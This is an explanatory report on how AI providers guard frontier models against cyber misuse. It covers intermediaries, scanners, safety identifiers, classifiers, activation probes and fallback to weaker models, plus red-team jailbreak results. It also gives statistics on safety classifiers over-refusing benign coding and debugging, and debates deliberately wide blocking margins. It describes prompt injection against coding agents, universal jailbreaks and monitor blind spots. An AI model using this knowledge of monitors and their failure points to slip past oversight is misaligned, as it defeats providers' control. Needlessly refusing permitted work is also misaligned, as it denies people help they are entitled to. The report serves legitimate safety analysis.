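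This sequence leaves out most of what the stranger wants. The scanner examines code, so the stranger cannot point it at the company's server. They also cannot connect the company's private code, because they have no access to it. The process ends in a repair instead of an attack.

Users can still change a good deal. OpenAI's *Run a Codex Security scan*, a guide to the version that works inside Codex, lists these choices:

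- the repository and the branch of the code to examine
- the whole codebase or a single folder
- a standard scan or a slower, more thorough one
- written guidance, such as which inputs an attacker controls and which area to examine first

Users of Codex Security can put standing guidance in a file in the repository, and in the cloud product they can inspect and edit the threat model. The steps always run in the same order: threat modelling, discovery, validation, analysis of possible attack paths, and a final report. Codex Security is therefore near the boundary between a constrained and an unconstrained product, because users can influence the model in their own words but cannot give it a different job.

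Requiring users to connect a repository is a weaker check than it seems, because having a copy of some code does not show that they own it, let alone the servers that run it. OpenAI tells people to scan an "authorized repository", but much server software is open source, and anyone may keep a copy. OpenAI's own example is a scan of OWASP Juice Shop, a public training application with deliberate flaws. If the company's server ran an open-source program, the stranger could have that program scanned without mentioning the company.

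Honest researchers also scan open-source code they do not own, so a provider that forbade this would lose much of the benefit of scanning. Requiring proof of ownership therefore protects private code well but public code poorly. A scanner that probes live servers would instead have to check who controls them.

Filtering the output involves a similar trade-off, because the evidence a defender needs to confirm a flaw also helps an attacker. Each Codex Security finding describes the input that an attacker controls, how the scanner tested the flaw and how easily someone could reach it. A package listed on Socket for running the scanner can return source code excerpts and steps for reproducing a flaw. Its documentation recommends limiting the results to authorised reviewers. Reproduction steps may fall well short of a reliable exploit, but they save an attacker some of the work.

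Where the scan runs also matters. OpenAI offers a remote service for scanning and patching, and a plugin that runs scans in Codex and stores the findings locally. Someone using the plugin already has a general coding agent open. If the scanner stops at a finding, they can ask the agent to continue, with only the agent's own safeguards to stop them.

The cloud product includes Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's less restricted access for verified defenders, but that access does not carry over to the API or to other versions of Codex Security. OpenAI said in August 2026 that Daybreak Blue removes the system-level screening that can block legitimate security requests. OpenAI thus seems willing to relax its screening when the product limits what users can do with the model. This is a sensible trade, but it makes the product's limits more important because the safeguards behind them are weaker.

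### Putting a person in between

An attacker who approaches a managed service has to persuade its staff to do the work. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* describes services where trained staff remain "hands-on-keyboard" and the customer receives the outcome. In *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), OpenAI adds that the approved partner keeps access to the models and agrees on the limits of each job with the client.

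A competent firm would want proof that the client is authorized to have the server tested. The stranger could forge a letter or impersonate an employee, but would also have to sign a contract, pay for the work and answer questions. If the deception succeeded, the report might describe weaknesses that the stranger could use. But the stranger could not ask the model follow-up questions or tell it to try again, and would leave far more evidence than someone typing into a chatbot.

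Relying on human operators also concentrates the risk in the firm's staff. They often work with a less restricted model, so one dishonest employee could do more harm than many customers. Safety also depends on how carefully the firm works. OpenAI says the safeguards on partners' work "can include" identity checks, defined testing scopes, logging and human oversight, depending on the job, so a given engagement may not have all of them.

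### The customer whom the provider cannot see

The main objection to mediated access is that an intermediary can hide the end user from the provider, as Duck.ai does to protect privacy. If the model refuses an attacker's request through one thin app, the attacker can try another app built on the same model, and the provider sees two businesses with no obvious connection.

Attackers look for access that hides them from the provider. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes professional middleware that gives attackers anonymous access to premium models. They also use software to register accounts automatically, move from one to the next and exploit free trials. Sophos found sellers on underground marketplaces offering brokered access to tools including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok.

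In a more extreme case, sellers marketed Xanthorox as an independent AI model for criminals, but Google reported in February 2026 that it relied on jailbroken commercial APIs. Trend Micro's *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox* describes testing it with requests for malicious code, which ordinary commercial chatbots refuse. Such an intermediary works against the provider. The provider can close the accounts behind the service, but it may never see the buyers, who lose only one supplier. These reports show that criminals want hidden access, but they don't show how many attacks would have failed without it.

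OpenAI offers honest intermediaries the safety identifier, an optional code that marks each end user's requests. If an app maker does not supply these codes, OpenAI cannot single out the user behind suspicious cyber activity, and it warns that it may suspend the whole organisation's access to the model. With the codes, it can suspend only the person responsible, after human review and warnings. App makers therefore have a strong reason to supply them, because one user's misuse could otherwise cut off service to every customer.

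The cyber suspensions are milder than the blocks OpenAI describes for biological and chemical misuse. OpenAI calls them temporary and mentions a seven-day period, during which users can appeal. In biology and chemistry, OpenAI says that a serious violation blocks the code completely and that the company has no way to unblock it.

An identifier still depends heavily on the intermediary:

- **New accounts.** A blocked user can return under a new code unless the app maker stops them from opening another account. OpenAI asks app makers to do this.
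- **Anonymous users.** Vercel tells developers to send a session code for anyone who has not signed in. The stranger may need only to start a new session.
- **Several apps.** Each app maker creates its own codes, so the same person will normally look like a different user in each app.
- **Dishonest intermediaries.** A service like Xanthorox could invent codes and spread one customer's requests across many of them.

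A safety identifier therefore helps a provider and an honest intermediary work together against a bad customer, but the provider cannot rely on it when the intermediary wants to protect the customer.

### Passing trusted access on

Hidden users are a greater concern when the intermediary has access to a less restricted model. The provider has checked the intermediary, but the intermediary's customers can use the model without passing that check. OpenAI therefore forbids anyone with ordinary Daybreak approval to resell the access, relay it, embed it in a product or extend it to customers. Approved organisations may use it only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. Those that want to serve customers must go through the partner program.

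The partner program accepts two kinds of offering, managed services and what OpenAI calls product integrations. In a product integration, a security company puts approved capabilities into "bounded product workflows and curated outputs". CrowdStrike, for example, uses OpenAI's cyber models in a product that assesses cloud risks and recommends repairs. In principle, neither kind gives the customer access to the unrestricted model.

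Anthropic has moved more slowly on products. A firm that has joined its verification program may use the access for its own security, but Anthropic requires separate approval for each service or product that the firm offers to customers. Serving customers without it is a ground for removal from the program. The rules changed in the autumn of 2026:

| | Earlier in October 2026 | Current rules |
|---|---|---|
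| Managed services | Could apply | Can apply |
| Constrained products | Could only express interest | Can apply for the lowest tier, for defensive work, with data retention on |
| Unconstrained products | Could only express interest | Cannot yet apply |
| Highest tier through third-party platforms | Not available | Not available |

In October, Anthropic excluded even a scanner whose customers could only start it or change its settings. Anthropic has also changed its definition of a managed service. The earlier version restricted the work to code and systems that the customer "owns or operates". The current one omits that phrase but adds a requirement that the firm's staff review whatever the customer receives. A reviewer might notice that a report would help an attacker, but a check on who owns the server would stop the work before it began. Anthropic's usage policy still applies, so the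 new definition does not permit attacks on other people's systems.

### Third-party platforms

Visibility is also a concern when a customer reaches a model through another company's platform. In April 2026, OpenAI introduced a model with fewer restrictions on cyber work. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warned that access to such models might come with limits, particularly through third-party platforms, where OpenAI may see less of the user, the environment and the purpose of a request.

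Four months later, OpenAI was offering both levels of Daybreak through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models (*Daybreak models are now available on AWS*, 2026). It had evidently decided that it could manage the problem for at least some models. It has not offered every model there, though. Both models that OpenAI lists for Daybreak on Bedrock are from the GPT-5.6 generation, and its instructions for the newer GPT-6 Cyber cover only Codex and OpenAI's own API.

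Anthropic offers the lower two of its three tiers through third-party platforms, such as coding tools built on Claude. To enrol, a user asks the platform for a link, signs in to Anthropic's verification portal and connects the two accounts. Only platforms that support the program can offer this, and the links expire quickly. Once the accounts are connected, Anthropic can identify the verified user even in another company's product, so it knows whose access to withdraw.

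A platform can reduce what a provider sees even when both companies know who the customer is. Anthropic's verification program normally requires human review of automated safety flags, which Bedrock does not yet support. As a result, the program is currently open on Bedrock only to organisations with an exemption from data retention.

### Misuse without an account

An attacker might not need an account with anyone. In prompt injection, the attacker plants text where someone else's AI tool will read it, and the model follows that text as if it came from the tool's user. If the target company has a coding agent that reads web pages or outside messages, the attacker could try to redirect it. The agent may already have permission to open files or run commands inside the company's network.

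The attacker is then harder to cut off, because the provider sees a legitimate customer whose agent has begun to behave strangely. Closing that customer's account would stop the agent but leave the attacker free to try another company. Identity checks do not help, because the person who passed them did nothing wrong.

Prompt injection gives an attacker much less control than direct access does. The attacker writes some of the model's instructions but may never see its answers, and can use only the tools and permissions that the victim has given the agent. Those permissions could still be more useful to the attacker than a more capable model, because they might remove the need for an exploit.

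Sandboxes are far more useful when the user is the victim than when the user is the attacker. A victim has good reason to keep the limits in place, and an agent with no network access has trouble reading hostile web pages or sending stolen data out. OpenAI cites both risks as reasons for keeping the network off by default, and advises people who turn it on to allow only trusted sites and review the results. Approval requests can also work, because they go to the person the attack would harm.

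More capable agents can still be vulnerable to prompt injection. *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders' Hands* (Mboizi, 2026) mentions that tests of GPT-5.6 found higher success rates for prompt injection when the model was working as an agent. The article gives no figures, so this is only a reason to expect that a model's resistance in conversation may not carry over to its work with tools.

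Attackers can also tamper with the software that an AI tool depends on. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that a group called TeamPCP targeted AI environments and software components this way. In related attacks, intruders tried to move from compromised AI software into the wider network, where they could deploy ransomware or extort the victim. Like prompt injection, such tampering turns a tool's legitimate access against its owner. Adding tools and platforms therefore creates some new targets, even as it limits what customers can do.

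### When mediation lowers the risk

The companies' published rules do not measure how often the same attacker, with the same model, succeeds through each of the five routes. OpenAI says that the safeguards on its API differ from those in Codex, but does not compare how well they work. The case for mediation therefore rests on how the products work and on who can see what users do and stop them.

A tool or platform lowers the risk of misuse when it removes something the attacker needs and cannot restore. A managed service does this if its staff check who owns the target. A scanner does this for private code, but less well for open-source code. A sandbox does this when the intermediary controls the network. In each case, someone must also be able to identify a malicious customer and end their access, whether that is the provider or an intermediary that keeps good records and has a reason to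 act on them.

A product that passes a stranger's prompts to the model and returns its answers moves the risk without reducing it. The product's operator then shares the job of spotting misuse, but may have less experience than the model provider and know less about attacks elsewhere. If the operator is careless, the provider may be worse off than if the stranger had opened an account with it directly.

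The limits built into a scanner matter most when the scanner contains a capability that the provider withholds from ordinary direct users. The scanner's maker can then give defenders more help without giving every customer direct control of a less restricted model. If anyone can get the same help from the API, an attacker will use the API instead, however well the scanner is designed. The provider's protection then depends on the API's safeguards.

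## Refusals, classifiers and weaker substitute models

Suppose the stranger opens an API account and asks for a working exploit for the software on the company's server. The request has to get past the model's training and several separate programs before the stranger receives anything useful. Each of these safeguards sometimes fails, so providers combine them in the hope that they won't all fail on the same request.

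### From prompt to reply

The first safeguard is the model's training. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex, its February 2026 coding model, to help fully with low-risk security questions and to refuse or deflect harmful actions such as stealing credentials. For high-risk dual-use requests, which fall between the two, the model gives a "safe completion", the most helpful answer it can give without the dangerous part. The stranger might get an explanation of the flaw and advice on patching it, but no exploit.

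A refusal depends on how the model interprets the conversation, so a misleading prompt can prevent it. OpenAI tested models on a fixed set of hostile cyber prompts, which it had designed to defeat earlier models. Astra on its own refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has also added training exercises, based on real security sessions, in which the model must act safely as well as answer safely. This matters for coding agents, which can do harm by running a command without writing anything objectionable.

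Outside the model, OpenAI uses a fast classifier to decide whether a message concerns cybersecurity, but not whether it is harmful. Messages about cybersecurity then go to a slower reasoning monitor, a language model that OpenAI trained to place content in its taxonomy of cyber requests. The category determines whether the user may see the response. The stranger's request would almost certainly reach the monitor, while a question about a pasta recipe never should. Both stages check the model's replies as well as the user's prompts, so an innocent-looking prompt that draws out an exploit can still trigger a block.

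A newer kind of safeguard monitors a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. An activation classifier, or probe, learns which patterns in these numbers tend to accompany harmful content. If the patterns in Astra suggest that such content may be coming, OpenAI's system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the conversation. If the check confirms the danger, the answer ends. Otherwise the text resumes, and an honest user may notice only a short pause.

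OpenAI introduced this system with two GPT-5.6 models and reserves the pause for higher-risk uses. OpenAI has to train new activation classifiers for each model because the activation patterns differ. With Astra, it also uses activations to help sort messages by topic. If any topic classifier flags a message, the message goes to the reasoning monitor.

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same Anthropic model, but Fable 5 is the public version and Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for both models, a probe first screens all of Fable 5's traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model. The system then combines both results to decide whether to block the conversation.

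Cost is one reason to start with a quick check. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the filtering system Anthropic introduced earlier in 2026 catches bad prompts more reliably than its predecessor and costs far less to run.

Only whoever runs the model can read its activations, so an intermediary can filter the API's inputs and outputs but cannot add a probe. The provider can use a probe as a safeguard that works the same way whether a request comes directly from a user or through a thin app that hides the user's identity.

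A classifier's training examples also affect what it catches. Anthropic began with a set of harmful cyber exchanges, added variations that imitated the jailbreaks it worried about most, and then added attacks that its automated testing systems had generated. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model uses tools, because it considers these the route to widespread abuse.

### The weaker substitute

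When Fable 5's classifiers flag a cyber request, Anthropic usually passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and tells the user that it has done so. This is far more useful to an honest user than a refusal. Attackers can learn from the notice which requests set off the classifiers, but without it honest users couldn't tell which model had done their work.

The arrangement differs for developers. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of the model, explains that flagged API requests were refused outright unless the developer had enabled the fallback to Opus 4.8.

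How much the safeguards reduce an attacker's chance of success depends on what happens after a classifier flags a response. In its launch announcement, Anthropic reported that the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on the company's cyber tests. But Anthropic ran those tests in a mode that blocked flagged responses instead of handing them to a weaker model, and nobody tried to evade the safeguards during the tests.

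A user whose requests go to Opus 4.8 still has that model's abilities. Anthropic's card compares the two models on a test that uses flaws in the Firefox browser. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 wrote a working exploit in 221 of 250 attempts (88.4%), while Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8%. On this test, the fallback to Opus 4.8 therefore cuts the success rate by about nine-tenths. The test left out the browser's sandbox and some other defences, so neither figure is the chance of breaking into a real user's browser.

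The safeguards may not flag an attempt immediately. On ExploitBench, the test of turning known Chrome flaws into exploits, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300. An attacker might get some work out of the stronger model before losing access to it, though that work could be of little use without a finished exploit. The three attempts that were not flagged may still have failed.

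The choice of substitute matters as much as the speed of the switch. Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's most recent Opus model. Anthropic had a newer one, Opus 5, by the time it released Fable 5.1 in September 2026, but it kept sending flagged requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that Opus 5 wrote working Firefox exploits in 52.4% of attempts with safeguards off, so it would have been a much more dangerous substitute. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 also hands flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8, and that Anthropic deliberately kept cybersecurity tasks out of Opus 5's training. The Firefox result suggests that leaving out those tasks does not stop a strong general coding model from learning to write exploits.

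Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 provides no uplift on cyber tasks over Opus 4.8, because the classifiers fired consistently on all its capability tests. This is convincing for exploits, which those tests require, but less so for finding flaws, because Fable 5.1's rules let everyone look for vulnerabilities in source code. On a test of open-source projects, Mythos 5.1 produced at least a crash in 78.7% of trials, while Opus 4.8 produced one for 61.5% of targets in June. A Fable 5.1 user who asked only for flaws would probably keep some of that advantage.

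OpenAI sent some high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to less capable models, while the monitor on Astra blocks responses in its high-risk categories. Providers also adjust safeguards to the model. Claude Sonnet 5 is much weaker than Mythos 5 at cyber tasks, and Anthropic gave it safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

### Four categories and a deliberate margin

A classifier needs a definition of what to block. In a post about Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories:

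| Category | What belongs there | Example | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Work that helps attackers far more than defenders | Writing ransomware | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Everyday work for security professionals that could do great harm | Developing an exploit | Block it for general users |
| Low-risk dual use | Work that leans towards defence | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
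| Benign use | Core security and IT work with little chance of abuse | Fixing a flaw that someone has already identified | Allow it |

A task can fall into the first category even if it has a legitimate purpose. Defenders regularly practise evading detection, for example, but Anthropic prohibits help with it because the technique is common in real attacks and could do great harm. Malware analysis counts as benign even though it involves handling dangerous code. These classifiers do not cover fraud and scams that involve no malware or other cyber element, although Anthropic has separate classifiers for some related subjects.

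The stranger's request for an exploit belongs in the second category, and so does the same request from a penetration tester hired by the server's owner. A more accurate classifier would not separate them, because both people did ask for an exploit. Anthropic blocks such work on Fable 5 until it has better ways to restrict access to people it trusts, though it exempts some vetted users through separate programs.

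The boundary between the two middle categories also moves as competitors release new models. Anthropic treats finding a vulnerability as high-risk if other widely available models could not easily find it, and as low-risk if they could. The reasoning is that blocking a search that any attacker could run elsewhere mostly hurts defenders. But this rule requires a classifier to estimate how hard a flaw is to find before anyone has found it.

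Anthropic handles some of this uncertainty with what it calls a safety margin. It sets the classifiers to block certain requests that are probably harmless, letting through only those that look very clearly safe. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate users. The margin also helps against minor jailbreaks, because someone who gets slightly past the classifiers may get help only with work that Anthropic had blocked as a precaution, and not with harmful work.

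Fable 5.1 still has a wide margin, but its rules on finding flaws are simpler. Anthropic allows all users to look for vulnerabilities in source code but blocks them from doing so in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which companies usually ship software. It considers searching binaries more typical of attackers, who often lack the source code. This rule is easier to apply than an estimate of difficulty, because a classifier can usually distinguish source code from binaries. Like the limits on a code scanner, the rule does less to stop the stranger if the server runs an open-source program. A request to turn a flaw into an exploit should still trigger a block.

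### How accurate the detectors are

Two measures describe a detector's accuracy. Recall is the share of harmful cases that it flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are truly harmful. A provider can usually raise recall by flagging more, at the cost of precision. OpenAI published unusually detailed figures for GPT-5.3-Codex:

| Safeguard | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Over 90% | No figure |
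| Reasoning monitor, user prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| Reasoning monitor, model responses | 88.8% | 24.1% |

When tested on responses, the monitor missed about one in nine harmful cases, and about three-quarters of its flags were wrong. OpenAI made this test deliberately hard by including jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version of the monitor and borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk dual use. Cybersecurity experts labelled all of these by hand. The monitor would probably do better on a plain request for ransomware. The topic classifier's figure comes from an easier test, which used data representing ordinary traffic and labels that OpenAI generated automatically.

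The monitor reads only what the topic classifier passes on, so the system catches a harmful response only if both stages flag it. If the topic classifier caught exactly 90% of harmful responses and the monitor caught 88.8% of those, the pair would catch about 80%. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different test sets. It may also be too low, since openly harmful requests are probably easier to recognise as cybersecurity than the average message on the subject. The system has more than one chance to catch a harmful exchange, because it checks both the prompt and the response, but these chances are not independent, since a disguise that works on the prompt may well work on the response.

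OpenAI says it chose high recall even though this would sometimes block low-risk work. It also lists the low precision as a remaining safety risk, because false alarms add to reviewers' work and can delay them in finding a real attacker.

In OpenAI's later tests, Astra's reasoning monitor performed about as well as the one for GPT-5.5. The tests used borderline cases from real traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour too rare to find in use. Astra is much more capable than GPT-5.5, so each harmful response that the monitor misses could do more damage. This makes the model's own refusals and the activation classifiers more important.

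Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" a test of prohibited and high-risk examples, meaning that they flagged essentially everything in it. The test measures only recall, so a classifier that flagged every message would also get a perfect score. The result can't be compared with OpenAI's lower figure of 88.8%, because OpenAI filled its test with cases chosen for their difficulty.

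### Why a good detector raises so many false alarms

Even a detector that rarely makes mistakes can produce mostly false alarms if harmful requests are rare. For example, suppose a provider handles one million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. Its detector catches 88.8% of the harmful ones, the recall figure for GPT-5.3-Codex's responses, and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones.

| Invented example | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
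|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | About 89 | About 11 | 100 |
| Harmless | About 5,000 | About 994,900 | 999,900 |

The detector correctly classifies about 99.5% of harmless conversations, but only about one in 57 of the conversations it flags is harmful, a precision of under 2%. Even a well-made detector can have this problem when only one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, because false flags from a tiny error rate on the rest far outnumber the correct ones.

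The provider's response to a flag therefore matters a great deal. If each flag suspends an account, the provider catches 89 harmful conversations but cuts off 5,000 innocent people. If each flag only starts a second check, most of those people may never notice. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the second check dismisses 95% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the true ones. About 250 false alarms and 84 true ones would remain, so roughly a quarter of the remaining flags would be correct, but the provider would miss four or five more harmful conversations. This is the main argument for putting a slower monitor behind a fast classifier, and for pausing an answer before deciding whether to end it.

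The example also shows why OpenAI's reviewers would see a different precision in practice from the reported 24.1%, which was measured on a test set built to be difficult. Ordinary traffic contains a much smaller share of harmful requests, which would lower precision, but also fewer borderline cases, which would raise it.

### What defenders lose

At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure counts every fallback, including those that correctly stopped harmful requests, so it puts an upper limit on total disruption but does not give the false-positive rate. The figure also covers biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities, as well as cybersecurity.

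An average over all users is a poor guide to the rate for security teams, whose sessions are far more likely to contain something a cyber classifier would flag. The rate also depends on the mix of tasks. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis saw the model fall back in roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index, which measures economically useful work.

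The launch figure soon went out of date. After a bypass technique led to the model's brief suspension in June, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

One small test suggests that the effect could be severe. The developer's blog Rentier Digital reports that BridgeMind, a benchmark project, reran its coding tests the day after Fable 5 returned. Nine of the 12 debugging tasks went to Opus 4.8, although Anthropic lists debugging as benign. BridgeMind scored those nine as zero, which caused most of the fall in the debugging score from 86.2 to 25.9. Twelve tasks are too few to estimate a general rate, and the zeros overstate the loss to users, who would still have received an answer from Opus 4.8.

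Endor Labs, a software security company, got the opposite result when it tested Fable 5 around the model's launch. The model worked on all 200 of the company's security-relevant coding tasks without a single safety refusal. The later classifier and the choice of tasks may each explain some of the difference. The two results suggest that the same safeguards can constantly obstruct one kind of coding while barely affecting another.

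Outside measurements also become outdated quickly. In *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, seconds0 tested how often the model refused harmless academic questions, and warned that Anthropic can retune the classifier at any time without changing the model. A defender whose task works today therefore cannot be sure it will work next month.

Some practitioners have adapted to the safeguards. Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release* advises teams to send explicit security work straight to Opus 4.8, so that the system doesn't switch models mid-task. It also suggests recording how often Fable falls back, to support a later application for trusted access. Its complaint is that the older model finds real bugs "just at last-generation rates". Defenders who follow this advice get predictable results but give up the newer model for the work where they may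 need it most.

Anthropic replies that a cautious launch let it offer the model's other abilities widely and soon, and that it would narrow the safeguards afterwards. The blogger thezvi defends this choice in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He argues that the realistic alternative was having only Opus, rather than a model that falls back to Opus 5% of the time, and that Anthropic was right to worry more about missed attacks than false alarms. He still wants the fallback rate to drop to 1% and then to 0.1%.

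This defence works well for most customers, who get a better model for nearly everything they do. It is weaker for security teams, who might otherwise have used the less restricted model that Anthropic gave to selected partners. These teams are no worse off than before Fable 5 existed, but they may be at a disadvantage to competitors with that access or attackers who get past the safeguards.

OpenAI's reply relies more on sorting users. It accepts that its monitor will flag valuable security work, and it offers verified defenders a version with fewer blocks. It also reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests, but that result covers sensitive subjects in general. Astra's standard safeguards still stop nearly all attempts to write an exploit that proves a flaw is real.

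Anthropic has since made some of the promised improvements. In its September tests, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5, though still more than Opus 5. It counted a block as a false positive only when the classifiers were not meant to block that use, so the count excludes intentional blocks, such as refusing an exploit to a hired penetration tester. Teams that mostly review and repair source code therefore gained a good deal from the new version, while those that write exploits or search compiled programs for flaws gained very little.

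## How well the safeguards resist deliberate attempts to break them

Recall and precision measure how well a detector handles a fixed set of examples, but an attacker whose request is blocked can reword it until something gets through. To find out how long that takes, companies and governments use red teams, people who attack a system with its owner's permission. Red teams look for jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across many prohibited requests, so an attacker who has one doesn't need to find a new one for each request.

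### What a jailbreak test measures

Testers usually report how much effort it took to break a safeguard, measured in hours of human work, number of tries or computing time. That figure means little without the range of requests the attack works on, because a prompt that unlocks one answer may be useless for the next. A good test also checks whether the model still gives competent answers under attack, since a prompt odd enough to get past a classifier may also degrade the model's output and leave the attacker with an exploit that doesn't run.

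For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI first checked whether a jailbreak unlocked behaviour that its policies forbid, then measured how much the jailbreak reduced the model's ability. It screened jailbreaks on part of ExploitBench, the benchmark of Chrome exploits, before using the full version. Under these criteria, a red team could get a few forbidden answers and still report no qualifying jailbreak.

Red teams often know things that a real attacker doesn't, such as why the monitor blocked a message. The hours a red team takes to break a safeguard therefore don't measure how long a criminal would need, and two teams' hours are comparable only if both teams had similar information.

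### OpenAI's models from February to September 2026

OpenAI's system cards report tests of the safeguards on four successive models. In this table, a GPU-hour is an hour of computing on one A100 chip or its equivalent.

| Model | Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI's red-teamers | 1,375 hours | 6 complete and 14 partial universal jailbreaks |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | AISI | About 10 hours | A universal jailbreak that scored 0.778 within 200 tries |
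| GPT-5.5 | AISI | 6 hours | A universal jailbreak that worked on every query supplied |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI's automated search | Over 700,000 GPU-hours | Best attack succeeded on 10% of tasks, then 0% after fixes |
| GPT-5.6 | AISI | Often a matter of hours | Universal jailbreaks in every round |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated search | At least 200,000 GPU-hours | New jailbreaks, which OpenAI then mitigated |
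| GPT-6 Astra | Four private organisations | No figure | No qualifying jailbreak |

Red-teamers tested GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards by trying to get past its reasoning monitor. OpenAI gave them six prohibited prompts and asked for universal jailbreaks that would work on all of them. It counted a jailbreak as partial if it worked on at least four. The campaign averaged one complete universal jailbreak per 229 hours of work. OpenAI noticed that the more skilled groups found universal jailbreaks faster, while the less skilled ones spent more time and reported none.

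A second campaign looked for individual prompts and answers that the monitor should have blocked. It took 2,151 hours and confirmed 132 misses, or about one every 16 hours, so a single gap was much easier to find than a reusable method. Both campaigns used slightly older models, and OpenAI changed the monitor several times during them, so these rates don't describe any one version of the system.

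AISI built its universal jailbreak, which used a single message from the user, in about ten hours. With GPT-5.5 it needed six hours, and the jailbreak also worked in longer sessions in which the model used tools. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI couldn't check the final fix because the version it received had a configuration problem. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, a summary of AISI's report, gives the same account. OpenAI says the launch version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from its other outside red teams, but this doesn't show that it blocked AISI's.

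OpenAI measured how much a jailbreak reduces GPT-5.6's capability. It tested the best jailbreak from its automated search using CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% for the ordinary model, so the jailbreak barely reduced its capability. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak had to keep getting past them over hundreds of tool calls, and it succeeded on 10% of tasks. OpenAI's fixes reduced that to zero for this jailbreak.

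AISI's results on GPT-5.6 are more worrying. Its jailbreaks let the model carry out long tasks, including finding flaws and developing exploits, and appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. AISI had a good deal of help, since it could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and could immediately see how the classifiers had labelled each message. OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate each reported jailbreak, but AISI expects further testing to turn up similar ones. In a few hours, experts with inside information found what OpenAI's enormous automated search was meant to find, which suggests that computing time alone is a poor measure of how hard a system is to break.

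Astra refused 91.5% of hostile cyber prompts, which suggests that it is harder to jailbreak. OpenAI generated half of those prompts with an attacker model it had kept out of training, so Astra could not have done well merely by recognising attacks it had seen. Astra also improved in tests where an automated attacker gets several attempts and needs only one to succeed.

The complete system also held up well. Neither jailbreaks reported against earlier models nor systematic variations on known attacks produced any qualifying exploits on ExploitBench. The new jailbreaks OpenAI found in its search did elicit help with developing exploits, though the company's testers had inside information that ordinary users lack.

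The four private organisations' clean result for Astra is good evidence of progress, but OpenAI's account of the red-teaming includes no such test by AISI, which had broken the safeguards of GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Four private organisations had also tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month, and OpenAI mitigated everything they found before launch, yet AISI still broke that model's safeguards in every round.

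### A newer test of Anthropic's models

A more independent comparison is *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. Franco used an attacker model, with no human expert involved, to try to jailbreak three Anthropic models. The attacker worked through 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including cybersecurity. Franco counted an apparent success only if at least four of five judge models from different companies called it harmful.

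The attacks that all three models faced succeeded in 2.72% of attempts against Fable 5, 5.76% against Opus 4.8 and 8.19% against Fable 5.1, the newest model. These rates cover every kind of harm, so they don't show that Fable 5.1 has the weakest cyber safeguards. Attempts to get help with exploits or ransomware almost never worked on either Fable model, while 9.24% of cybersecurity attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8.

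That pattern fits Anthropic's decision to put its heaviest classifiers on Fable's cyber requests. It also shows a drawback of falling back to Opus 4.8 when a request triggers those classifiers, because the attacker then gets a model that is less capable but easier to jailbreak on cyber requests.

Franco used a different attacker model for Fable 5.1 than for the other two, which may explain part of the gap. The judges also disagreed widely on how many of the 6,840 apparent successes were harmful. One put it at 20% and another at 66.5%, so a study with other judges could report very different rates from the same answers. The judges only read the answers, so the study does not show whether a jailbroken model's exploit would have worked.

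### What 200 tries can tell us

AISI's score of 0.778 for GPT-5.3-Codex, on the usual reading, means that the jailbreak worked at least once in 200 tries for about 78% of the test requests. It could still have failed on many of those tries.

Suppose that every try has the same chance of success, *p*, and that no try affects another. The chance that all 200 fail is then (1 − *p*)^200. Since the chance of at least one success is 0.778, the chance of total failure is 0.222, which gives:

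*p* = 1 − 0.222^(1/200) ≈ 0.0075

Each try would then succeed about 0.75% of the time. An attacker would need 92 tries for an even chance of success, and 133 tries on average to succeed once. A person typing into a chat window might give up long before that, but an attacker could write a short program to repeat the attempts automatically.

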